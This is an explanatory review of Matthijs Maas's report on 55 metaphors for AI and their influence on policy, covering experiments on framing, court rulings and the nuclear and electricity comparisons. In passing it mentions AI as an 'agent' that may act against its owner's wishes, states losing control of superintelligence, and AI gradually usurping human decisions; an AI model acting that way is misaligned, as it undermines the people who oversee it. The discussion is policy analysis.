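# Matthijs Maas's "AI is Like…": a review of AI metaphors and their effect on policy

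## What is the report, and how does it say metaphors affect policy?

*AI is Like…*, a 2023 report by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 55 comparisons that people use to describe artificial intelligence (AI). Some call AI the new electricity, others liken it to nuclear weapons, and critics of language models call them "stochastic parrots", systems that string together likely words without understanding them. Maas, who wrote the report for the think tank now called the Institute for Law & AI, argues that the choice of comparison matters at every step of a society's response to a technology, from the first research to court cases.

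Maas is a senior research fellow at the institute. According to its staff page, *Dr Matthijs M. Maas*, he has a PhD in law from the University of Copenhagen and a background in diplomacy and security think tanks. In 2025 he published a book on the global governance of AI with Oxford University Press. The institute was still called the Legal Priorities Project when the metaphor report came out. In *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, the institute traces its origins to Harvard Law School in 2019, where Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez wanted to find out which areas of legal research would have the most impact. A reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Institute for Law and AI*, gives the founding year as 2020 and describes the project's purpose as legal research to reduce existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and help future generations flourish.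 The staff looked at pandemic preparedness and the design of institutions before deciding to work only on AI.

The metaphor report is the second of four AI Foundations Reports. In the first, from September 2023, Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed models for international AI institutions. The third reviews terms for advanced AI, and the fourth surveys research on how to govern it. A list at the end of the third report, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, dates the metaphor report to October 2023. Maas announced it together with the third and fourth on 28 November, in the forum post *Three new reports reviewing research and concepts in advanced AI governance*. He recommended it as a primer for readers who want to recognize when a policy argument relies heavily on an analogy, and to know what other framings people could pick.

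Maas wants people to notice when they are using analogies, know the alternatives, and have some way of judging between them. He does not want to rid the debate of analogies, and doubts that anyone could. He also does not rank them. In his view, a metaphor cannot be "wrong", only more or less suitable for a given purpose or set of values, so a comparison that works well for a safety regulator may work badly for a court. A factual claim made through a comparison can still be false.

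The web version of the report doesn't explain how Maas found his sources. It lists no databases, search terms or rules for inclusion. For the third report in the series, he names the kinds of material he used, from academic papers to public forums. In the fourth, *Advanced AI governance*, Maas (2023) sets out four criteria for including a work and estimates that he captured at best about 70% of the research on many of the questions. For the metaphors, he says only that the survey is "non-exhaustive". The 55 comparisons are therefore one scholar's collection, and their number doesn't show how often people use each one or which ones legislators hear.

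### What counts as an analogy

Strictly, a metaphor implies a comparison between two unlike things, while an analogy is a non-literal comparison used to explain or predict. Maas treats the two words as near synonyms because people seem to process both in similar ways. His working definition of an analogy is a communicated framing that describes an AI issue through terms, similes or metaphors that refer to a different phenomenon, technology or historical event. That other thing must be comparable to the AI issue, or people must assume it is, in one or more respects that matter for how to evaluate or respond to the issue.

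A speaker who compares AI to nuclear weapons describes AI through a different technology and assumes that the two are alike in some way, for instance in their value to rival states. That likeness matters for policy because states have negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. The word "assume" in the third part means that a poor comparison is still an analogy. The word "terms" in the second part matters because a single label can imply a comparison without anyone stating it, as "frontier model" does for the most advanced AI systems.

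Some labels become what Maas calls foundational metaphors, which are so deeply embedded in larger policy programs that people may forget they are metaphors. The international relations scholar Jordan Branch had already used the term in *What's in a Name?* (2021) for metaphors that a speaker implies by using a particular label and never states outright. Maas instead emphasizes how entrenched the metaphor is, so a newly coined label could meet Branch's definition but would have to become established in policy to meet Maas's.

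### The five stages

Maas begins with how metaphors affect invention. He cites a definition of creativity as the ability to see a puzzling phenomenon as an unexpected instance of a familiar pattern. If that is right, the patterns people know will affect what they think of building. Metaphors also affect where money and talent go. In the early 2000s, after General Motors abruptly canceled its EV1 electric car and the industry slumped, some people began describing electric vehicles as a "computer on wheels". Maas reports the argument that this phrase did much to keep engineers and investors interested.

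His Soviet example shows the opposite effect. In the early 1950s, anti-American campaigners called cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, a "bourgeois pseudoscience", and Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the analogy between man and machine. The dominant view in Soviet science became that computers were "tools to think with", not "thinking machines". Researchers turned to managing large, complex systems, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognize even the label "AI" until 1987. Meanwhile, the American defense research agency DARPA ran a $1 billion program from 1983 to 1993 to build "machines that think". It is hard to say how much of this difference the metaphor explains. The same campaigns also attacked genetics and linguistics, which involved no man-machine analogy, and Soviet work on computers themselves went ahead because the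 state and the military valued it.

The next stage is the academic study of a technology's effects. How people describe a technology influences which disciplines study it, and so which methods researchers apply and which risks they raise. Maas's example is the analogy between software code and legal text. Lawyers are used to asking what a legal text means and how it affects the people subject to it. Once they saw code as a similar kind of text, they could ask the same questions about a program and leave the programming techniques to others. Maas gives less support for this stage than for the other four, with one example and no case in which a discipline failed to study a technology because it lacked a good analogy.

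Maas says more about the regulatory agenda, meaning which issues policymakers take up. Terms can draw attention to an issue or away from it. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines emphasized the injuries these weapons inflict, and Maas cites research that credits this focus with strengthening their campaigns. Campaigners against autonomous weapons tried something similar with "killer robots" but had less success, so a vivid phrase is not enough. Mines had also maimed many people by the time the campaign against them gained momentum, and the injuries themselves may have helped the campaign more than the way campaigners described them.

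Terms also affect who can work together. A broad phrase such as "ethical AI" lets groups with different aims support one program, because nobody has to settle what "ethical" means. Lawyers call this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which the parties agree on what to do without having to agree on why. Definitions also affect how governments think countries compare in AI. In the third report, Maas cites a finding by Murdick and others that an analyst's definition of AI research determines which metrics the analyst uses to compare countries, and therefore which country seems to be "ahead".

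That last finding is about a definition, though, and a definition of AI research need not compare AI with anything. Maas reasonably treats definitions as the most specific kind of framing, but this means that part of his evidence for the power of metaphors is really evidence for the power of terms in general. Someone could accept that legal definitions matter a great deal and still doubt that calling AI "the new electricity" changes much.

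Once an issue is on the agenda, the metaphor used for it affects which problems policymakers see and which tools they consider. Early debates about nanotechnology compared it to asbestos, which brings to mind lung damage that people understood only after using the material widely, and to genetically modified organisms, which bring to mind public resistance. Officials who call AI a "product" will tend to think of product safety law. Maas does not claim that such effects are overwhelming, and he cites a 2011 experiment in which different metaphors for crime shifted people's preferred policies without overturning the majority view.

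Proposals for international AI bodies contain less obvious comparisons, usually by naming an existing organization as the model. An "IAEA for AI" refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and suggests that AI is a dangerous technology that needs inspectors. A "CERN for AI" refers to the European particle physics laboratory and suggests a shared scientific project too expensive for one country. Other proposals use the World Trade Organization or the UN's climate science panel as the model. In these "reflected analogies", as Maas calls them, the speaker compares two institutions and so implies a comparison between AI and the older institution's subject matter. The implied comparison can affect whether policymakers think a new body is necessary and whether they think it is feasible. *International AI Institutions*, the first report of the series, by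 Maas and Villalobos, describes what each type of institution does and collects the criticisms of it.

The fifth stage is legislation and the courts, where people routinely reason by analogy, especially in common law countries, whose judges decide new cases by comparing them with old ones. Maas gives several reasons for this. The legal scholar Gregory Mandel has argued that people see new technologies and disputes through frames they already have, and that they feel more comfortable with the law as it stands. Legal work also involves much more solving of the problem at hand with existing principles than looking for new problems. Finally, extending an existing law takes fewer resources than writing a new one.

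For Maas, the most fundamental reason is that courts can use an analogy to decide a case without reconsidering what the law is for. This too is an incompletely theorized agreement, since judges who disagree about a statute's purpose may still agree that a new device resembles an old one. The advantage is greatest in international law, where amending a treaty can take many years of negotiation and governments have often preferred to treat cyberattacks as conduct that existing rules already cover.

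In court, opposing sides usually offer competing analogies. Maas calls disputes such as the copyright suits over AI image generators "battles of analogies." A legislature cannot avoid this problem just by writing a precise definition, because courts in many countries read statutory terms according to their ordinary meaning, and a judge may understand "frontier AI" quite differently from the engineers who use the term.

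### Two cases: data and cyberspace

The report's clearest example is about data rather than AI itself. Maas compares four metaphors for data: oil, sunlight, a public utility and labor. A hypothetical company whose navigation app collects location records from millions of phones can show how much these metaphors differ.

Someone who thinks of data as oil will see the records as a valuable commodity that belongs to whoever extracted it, in this case the company. On this view, the government's main concern will be supply, and whether rival states have more. Bot Populi's *Why metaphors for data matter* credits the metaphor to Clive Humby's remarks in 2005. Maas objects that oil has no history worth asking about before it comes out of the ground, while the location records describe people who may not have agreed to their collection or may be harmed by their use. He adds that the metaphor can mislead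 even those who care mainly about competition between states, because it distorts their assessment of who has the better data for military AI.

If data is like sunlight, the records are a resource that is everywhere and ought to benefit everyone, so the company should share them, perhaps with city planners and researchers. This view gives less attention to a user's claim to privacy. People who call data a public utility also want broad access, but they expect it to require public money and new institutions. The Economist describes data in this sense as a digital counterpart to roads or railways. A data trust, a body that looks after data on behalf of others, might hold the records and decide who may use them. Phone owners have the strongest position under the labor metaphor. They produced the records by moving about, so they have a claim of ownership against the company, and some supporters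 of this view have proposed data unions that could bargain for them.

The four views lead to four different answers on who should control the records, even though nobody disagrees about what the records are. But a metaphor doesn't settle a policy by itself, because it has many features and its policy implication depends on which of them the speaker picks up. In the BBC's *Data is not the new oil*, the author prefers sunlight to oil for a reason that has little to do with sharing. Oil is finite and data practically unlimited, so comparing them gives a wrong idea of how the big technology firms operate and of what to do about their power. The sunlight metaphor leads to a better analysis of corporate power in the BBC piece, while in Maas's report it leads to pooling data for the public good. Maas also does not point to any law that took its shape because legislators thought of data as oil.

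Maas links the "cyberspace" metaphor to a specific institution, US Cyber Command. He quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who contrasts three names for the internet. "World Wide Web" suggests something that grew organically and lies beyond regulation, while "Information Superhighway" suggests infrastructure that the federal government pays for and regulates. "Cyberspace" suggests a place, which may be a lawless frontier or another territory under state control. The US military took the territorial view and, as Branch describes, for more than a decade treated the internet and related systems as a "domain" of conflict like land, sea, air and outer space. Maas writes that this framing expanded the military's role in cybersecurity, supported the creation of US Cyber Command, and influenced how lawyers apply international law to cyber operations. "Supported" seems the right strength of claim,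 because a government worried about foreign hackers might well have given the job to its military under any name. But treating cyberspace as a domain made it seem natural for the armed forces to extend their existing work there and to have a command for it.

### Reception

The Regulatory Review summarized the report in 2024, using Cyber Command as one of its main examples. In *Metaphors for AI* (2025), a survey of research on the subject, Brigitte Nerlich finds Maas's list distinctive because it explicitly addresses what each metaphor implies for policy. Pease, Ackerman and Murray-Rust cite the report in *God, Servant, Master or Friend?* (2026) as background to their work on metaphors for creative AI. All three sources describe the report approvingly or neutrally, and none tests its account of the five stages.

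## Is there evidence that metaphors change opinions and rulings?

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), which Maas cites, Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do, and two coders sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and social reform (better schools, less poverty). Of those who read about a beast, 74% favored enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Only 15 students said the metaphor had influenced their answer, while most pointed to the statistics.

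A second experiment changed only one word in the report, calling crime either "a beast" or "a virus" ravaging Addison. Of the people who read "beast", 71% favored enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". The effect disappeared when people just thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without either word. In a version that asked people which part of the problem they would investigate, the metaphor had an effect when it came at the start of the report but not when it came at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that readers use the metaphor to interpret the facts that come after it.

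Maas cautions that the majority favored the same policy under both metaphors. This is right for the main figures, but it depends on how one counts answers that call for more police. In the one-word experiment, 31% of answers proposed only more police, and some of the people who gave them saw police mainly as a way to prevent crime. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky took this into account, 59% of readers given the beast metaphor favored enforcement, compared with 37% of those given the virus metaphor, so the metaphor changed which policy had the majority.

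### The dispute over the crime experiment

Maas does not mention that other researchers failed to find the effect. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) pointed out that the original design had no neutral version, so it couldn't show which metaphor influenced people, or by how much. They added a version that simply called crime "a problem". The rest of the crime report contained phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which fit both a beast and a virus, so they also wrote a version without them. In two of their four experiments, they asked for people's preferences both before and after reading.

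None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. The first three, with about 250 people each, were too small to detect a weak effect reliably, but the last had 1,026 participants. Steen and colleagues scored each person from 0 to 2 by counting how many of their two preferred policies involved enforcement. The averages were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Reading about crime did increase people's preference for enforcement. In the first American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 before the report to 1.15 after it, whichever word the report used.

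Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five policy options differently. In 2011, people had rated neighborhood watch programs as slightly closer to enforcement than to reform. By 2014 they rated them as closer to reform, perhaps because of the news about race and policing in between. Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran a new experiment with 526 people and pooled the results with part of the data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment. When neighborhood watch was classified as enforcement, virus readers were more likely than beast readers to choose enforcement. When it was classified as reform, 34.0% of beast readers and 29.6% of virus readers chose enforcement, which is the original pattern in a much weaker form.

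This reanalysis is not very convincing on its own, because the neighborhood watch option accounts for most of the effect and the reclassification came after the failed replication. A second new experiment avoids the problem by offering 521 people a choice between more street patrols and better education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who read the beast metaphor and 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor. So there probably is an effect, but this gap is less than half the one from 2011. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had written that the metaphor made a larger difference than party affiliation. In the 2015 experiment, the gap between Republicans and Democrats was 22 percentage points, nearly three times the gap between the metaphors.

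Experiments on other political topics also point to a small effect. Across 91 experiments from 2000 to 2017, with 34,783 participants, a metaphorical frame moved people in the expected direction by an average of 0.11 standard deviations more than a non-metaphorical one. If one reader of each version were picked at random, the reader of the metaphor would hold the view closer to its message about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The average effect was 0.04 in experiments that changed only some of the wording, and 0.22 in those that presented the whole issue through a comparison, such as covering an election as a contest of military-style strategies. But texts that use a comparison throughout also tend to give readers different information, so the larger effect is harder to attribute to the metaphor alone.

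### Experiments on AI

Several of Maas's 55 comparisons, such as brain, mind and agent, describe AI in human terms. In ordinary writing, such comparisons are often made through verbs, as when a journalist writes that a model "thinks". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this language in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a study of 815 people in the United States. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or neutral wording. For example, one version of a sentence said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

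Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues analyzed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that an effect is absent. With the two technologies combined, the data favored no effect on twelve of the thirteen measures and were inconclusive on the other.

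The remaining 97 participants read articles about the catastrophic risks of AI, and they did become more negative about AI's impact on society and less confident in safety testing. One article suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons, but the articles also argued at length that AI is dangerous, so nobody can tell how much the comparison contributed. The result on safety testing is also weaker because the questions on that topic differed before and after the reading, and this group had no comparison group of its own. The question about society was the same both times. The result was inconclusive on loss of human control, which such articles might have been expected to affect most.

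A text's argument seems to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms, at least after one sitting. Hou and colleagues note that years of exposure could have a larger effect. Their neutral texts avoided human-like verbs but did not replace them with another comparison, so the experiment did not test one analogy against another.

Chen, Dharmasiri and Kim (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, came closer to doing so. They showed 470 people a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video at all. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that language models have mental capacities such as intentions and memory, and the result held up in a second study with 604 people. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) reports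 an earlier experiment in which people planned a trip with a person they believed was an AI system. The experiment varied how warm and how competent the metaphor for the system sounded, and measured what people expected of the system and how they rated it afterwards. Both experiments measured what people think of a system they might use, but not what they think the government should do about it.

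*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, is the nearest test of whether metaphors change opinions on policy. In a nationally representative American survey, people who read a text that framed AI as "Pandora's box" gave less support to AI, on questions about developing, funding and banning it, than people who read one about "social progress". Because Pandora's box is a warning as well as a metaphor, and social progress is a promise, a literal warning might have worked just as well. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that literal positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulating it.

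Some lawyers worry that human-like language will shift blame from companies to their software. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 students read about "Dr. AI", a chatbot whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and led to one death. One version made the chatbot the subject of the sentences, so that it "made an error" and "recommended" the cure. The other described it as a product made by the company. The students rated the AI's responsibility at an average of 50 out of 100 in the first version and 49 in the second. A difference appeared only in a statistical model that included people's experience with AI, where students with little experience blamed the chatbot more if it was the subject. In the same model, making the chatbot the subject also reduced the blame on the company, although the company's average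 rating was slightly higher in that version, at 72 against 69. The small sample and mixed results make the study weak support for the worry.

### The metaphors people choose themselves

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI. They collected over 12,000 responses between May 2023 and August 2024 and grouped them into 20 common types. The most frequent were a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, and a search engine, at 9%. Only 0.5% compared AI to a thief. Over the period, the share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34%. "Teacher" and "friend" became more common, and "computer" and "search engine" less so.

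None of the 20 types is a nuclear weapon or electricity, though both are prominent in policy debates. This may be because Cheng and colleagues asked people for a metaphor for how AI *works*, which invites them to think about its mechanism rather than its effects on the world. Still, the comparisons policy experts argue over may not be the ones voters have in mind.

The metaphors people used for AI correlated with how much they trusted it. Age, gender, race and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors, and the warmth, competence and human-likeness they implied, raised this to 21%. "God" and "brain" were among the metaphors that best predicted trust, and "thief" predicted distrust. But an illustrator who has lost work to an image generator may call AI a thief because they already distrust it. The survey cannot distinguish this from the metaphor causing the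 distrust.

### Legislators

The average effect on the public is small, but lawmakers may be more or less susceptible. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a faulty facial recognition match, some offered expert information, and others gave only basic facts about the think tank. Legislators who got a story were 30% more likely to engage with the email than those who got only the basic facts, and expert information did about as well. Whether the email emphasized economic competition or ethical harm made no difference.

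This is good evidence, from actual politicians, that stories get attention. But "engage" here means clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. The emails did not compare AI with anything, and a click is weak evidence of how a politician will vote.

### What judges do with analogies

A bad analogy should sway judges less than survey respondents, because opposing lawyers attack each comparison and judges have to give reasons. But a written opinion cannot show how the judge would have ruled without the comparison. The best available check is whether the ruling had other grounds that would have been enough.

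Maas gives the example of American courts in the 2000s treating search engines like newspaper editors. In *Langdon v. Google* (2007), a man sued to make search companies carry his political advertisements. The judge relied on a Supreme Court ruling that a state cannot force a newspaper to print something. But Langdon would have lost much of his case without that comparison, because the judge also held that the companies had statutory immunity and that the constitutional right to free speech binds the government, not private firms. The comparison mattered more in *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), in which democracy activists sued the Chinese search company for leaving their writing out of its results. The judge dismissed the case on free speech grounds, reasoning that choosing and ranking search results resembles an editor's choice of which stories to run. If he had compared Baidu with a telephone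 company, which has to carry everyone's calls, the activists might have got further.

For chatbots, the dispute is over Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. It does not protect a company from liability for content it helped to create, because the company is then an "information content provider" itself. Maas expects a great deal to depend on what chatbots are compared to. If a chatbot is like a search engine, its maker may have some protection for false statements. If it writes something new, the maker may have to pay for them, which would make many chatbots less profitable.

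Two well-known chatbot rulings from May 2025 did not depend on this choice. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely accused him of embezzlement. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, partly because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a boy who had died by suicide sued the maker of the chatbot he had been talking to. The company argued that the chatbot's output deserved the same free speech protection as video games and other media. Judge Anne Conway replied that her decision depended on *how* the chatbot was similar to those media, not on whether it was. She was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, and she let product liability claims go ahead. Of all these judges, she came closest to the scrutiny Maas wants.

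The artists who sued Stability AI and Midjourney in 2023 called the companies' image generators "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their training images. Critics of the lawsuit said a better comparison was an "art inspector" who takes every possible measurement of a picture. On that view, training either falls outside copyright law or counts as fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a license. Judge William Orrick did not choose between the two comparisons. In October 2023 he dismissed most of the claims and told the artists to explain what they meant by compressed copies. In August 2024, after the artists revised their complaint, he allowed the main copyright claims to proceed because a model might contain a work in mathematical form. By then the dispute was about what the model contains, a factual question to which "collage tool" had been a guess at the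 answer.

Two judges disagreed about an analogy in rulings on AI models trained on books, issued two days apart in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors argued that a model trained on their books would flood the market with competing works. Judge William Alsup answered that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well, since that also leads to more competing books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy" because teaching children to write doesn't enable one person to produce countless competing works with almost no effort. He thought market harm would often be the most important question in such cases.

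Both companies nevertheless won on training. Alsup had a reason separate from the schoolchildren analogy, because he found that training a model uses the books for a very different purpose from reading them. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had brought no meaningful evidence of harm to their market. The analogy also did not help Anthropic defend the pirated books it had kept in a permanent library. Alsup held that keeping them was not fair use, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Although the analogy did not decide who won, it settled one step of Alsup's reasoning. Authors who could prove that AI-written books were displacing their own would have a strong case before Chhabria, while Alsup would not count that kind of harm.

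The clearest sign of an analogy changing a judge's mind comes from *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a case about an AI tool for legal research. Ross had trained the tool on summaries of court opinions from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left it to a jury to decide whether copyright protected those summaries. In February 2025 he ruled that it protected even a summary that quotes an opinion word for word. He explained that this had become clear to him once he compared the editor to a sculptor, who chooses what to cut away from a block of marble. He also rejected Ross's fair use defense, and the company appealed to the Third Circuit. The sculptor analogy bore on a point that mattered to the outcome, but it described the work of a legal editor, and Bibas did not need an analogy for AI to reach his ruling.

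## What do the 55 analogies suggest about AI's future and its regulation?

The report centers on a table that Maas calls an atlas. It sorts descriptions of AI into five themes and lists the issues each description brings to policymakers' attention. The table below gives a few entries from each theme.

| Theme | Rows | Examples and the concerns they raise |
|---|---|---|
| Essence: what AI is | 13 | *Black box*: nobody can explain the system or answer for it. *Trick*: hype exaggerates what AI can do. |
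| Operation: how AI works | 9 | *Agent*: the system follows its incentives, perhaps against its owner's wishes. *Pattern-matcher*: it mimics understanding and repeats biases. |
| Relation: how people relate to AI | 10 | *Tool*: reliability and engineering. *Moral patient*: AI's own welfare might matter. |
| Function: how people use AI | 15 | *Judge*: bias and due process. *Labor substitute*: lost jobs, retraining and compensation. |
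| Impact: AI's side effects | 9 | *Societal pollutant*: worse information online. *Usurper of human decision-making*: people gradually surrender control. |

There are 56 rows, not 55, and neither number is a count of analogies. Maas defines an analogy as a description of AI in terms of something else, but "labor substitute" and "generator of legal uncertainty" just state what AI does, as do most rows in the impact theme. Other rows contain several analogies. For example, electricity, fire and the internal combustion engine share one row.

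The last column of the atlas is also narrower than a forecast, because it only names issues. For nuclear weapons, it lists "Geopolitical impacts; state development races; global proliferation," without predicting a race or recommending a treaty. Other writers connect the analogies to possible futures. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), for example, goes from the nuclear comparison to irreversible disasters such as runaway automation, and from there to audits, incident reports and export controls. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor state that their title is a description of AI, a prediction about it and a prescription for how to treat it.

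### AI as a nuclear weapon

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) writes that the nuclear comparison appears to have "won out" over all the others. She has good evidence from Washington. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended racing to advanced AI through a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

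In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a whole policy on the nuclear comparison. They find that comparisons to electricity, ordinary software and the printing press fail to emphasize the danger to national security. They prefer comparisons to nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which add to a country's power and can also cause mass destruction. They chose the nuclear comparison partly because it emphasizes the danger, so it can't also be evidence that the danger is real.

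Hendrycks and colleagues describe a future in which states race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that wins the race could dominate the others, and a state that hurries could lose control of its AI. Either outcome would endanger its rivals, so they have a reason to sabotage the project first, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers. If every state expects this, none will try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which any nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. They also compare AI chips to uranium and want governments to track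 them and keep them from terrorists and small hostile states.

Mutual assured destruction deters a country from using weapons it already has, while the AI version has to deter a country from building something. Nuclear history gives less reason to expect that to work. States have sometimes sabotaged each other's programs, as with the Stuxnet worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. But Hendrycks and colleagues also mention that the United States considered crippling China's program in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, which could start a nuclear war.

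The comparison between chips and uranium is only partly right. Both are physical goods with few suppliers. But Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. Anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it. Kapoor and Narayanan write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Chip controls may therefore limit who can train the largest models, but they do much less to limit who can run a model after its release.

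Comparing AI to the Manhattan Project is also likely to make people forget about investors, because the project was a wartime government program, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Stopping the AI boom might crash it. Tooze also suspects that people like these comparisons because they know how the story ended, with an arms race that governments managed to control.

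Gibbons finds one part of the comparison helpful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a powerful model. The harm from a model comes later and less directly, when other people misuse it. But in both cases one person has great power over the safety of millions, which makes many Americans uncomfortable.

People who accept the nuclear comparison can still disagree about policy, because nuclear history contains many precedents. The congressional commission treated the Manhattan Project as a model to copy. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the same history but argue against a Manhattan Project for AI, because China could watch the site by satellite and might attack before the work was finished. Other writers draw on nuclear power stations. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain,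 describes proposals to make AI developers show that certain risks stay below a set limit, as nuclear safety regulation does. In that future, AI is a hazardous industry with inspectors, accident reports and insurance, and no one needs to threaten data centers. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, likewise consider domestic AI governance more urgent than building international frameworks.

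Hatz accepts that AI and nuclear weapons differ in many ways but thinks the comparison is still useful. It provides concepts such as deterrence and examples of failed policies to avoid, and it makes radical proposals more respectable because world leaders once took similar ones seriously. But applying the lessons of those failures requires knowing how AI differs from uranium, which people have to learn by studying AI. The precedent for radical proposals is also mixed. Governments discussed the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

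*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives a more practical reason for the choice: AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence, and bringing in other precedents, such as chemical weapons treaties, would fragment the argument. This is a sensible reason to limit a short paper to one precedent, but a weaker reason for a government to consider only one.

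### AI as electricity

The atlas puts "the new electricity" under "generally enabling technology", where the concerns are economic: use across many industries, increasing returns to scale, and whether workers or owners of capital get the gains. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies and expect AI to be another.

Their forecast depends on separating three processes that move at different speeds. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organizations have to change how they work. Electricity shows why the last process can take so long. Factories used to have one central steam engine that drove the machines through shafts and belts. As the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains in *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* (here "GPTs" are general-purpose technologies), electricity raised productivity only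 once factories changed that layout.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They expect people to stay in charge and to spend more and more of their working time controlling AI. They think the harms are likely to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. They want governments to help useful AI spread and to make society better able to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

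But slow adoption by businesses does not prevent misuse, because attackers need not wait for it, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. For misuse they use a different precedent, programs that search software for security flaws. These have outperformed people for years and are free to download, yet they have been used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want more security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They consider this less burdensome than restricting AI models.

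Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage, because power and water systems can run for years on unpatched software, and a cure for a new virus takes far longer to develop than the virus takes to spread. Whether they are right is the main disagreement between the two camps on misuse. The answer depends on how quickly defenders can find and fix weaknesses, and comparing AI to uranium or electricity can't settle that.

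AI also differs from electricity in that it can help to build better AI. For this reason, Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. The history of factories slowly replacing their shafts and belts would then be a poor guide to how fast AI's abilities grow, though it could still be a good guide to how fast society changes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect people and organizations to set the pace of that change, although they also say that adapting will take "dramatic institutional change".

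The electricity comparison could support much heavier regulation than Narayanan and Kapoor want. Many governments treated power companies as natural monopolies and controlled their prices, or took them into public ownership. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the history of how electricity spread, but someone who drew on this regulatory history might propose price limits for AI companies.

### AI as another species

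Narayanan and Kapoor oppose the view of AI as "akin to a separate species", highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. The atlas doesn't list species as an analogy, but it lists similar ones, including organism, animal, alien, and next evolutionary stage or successor.

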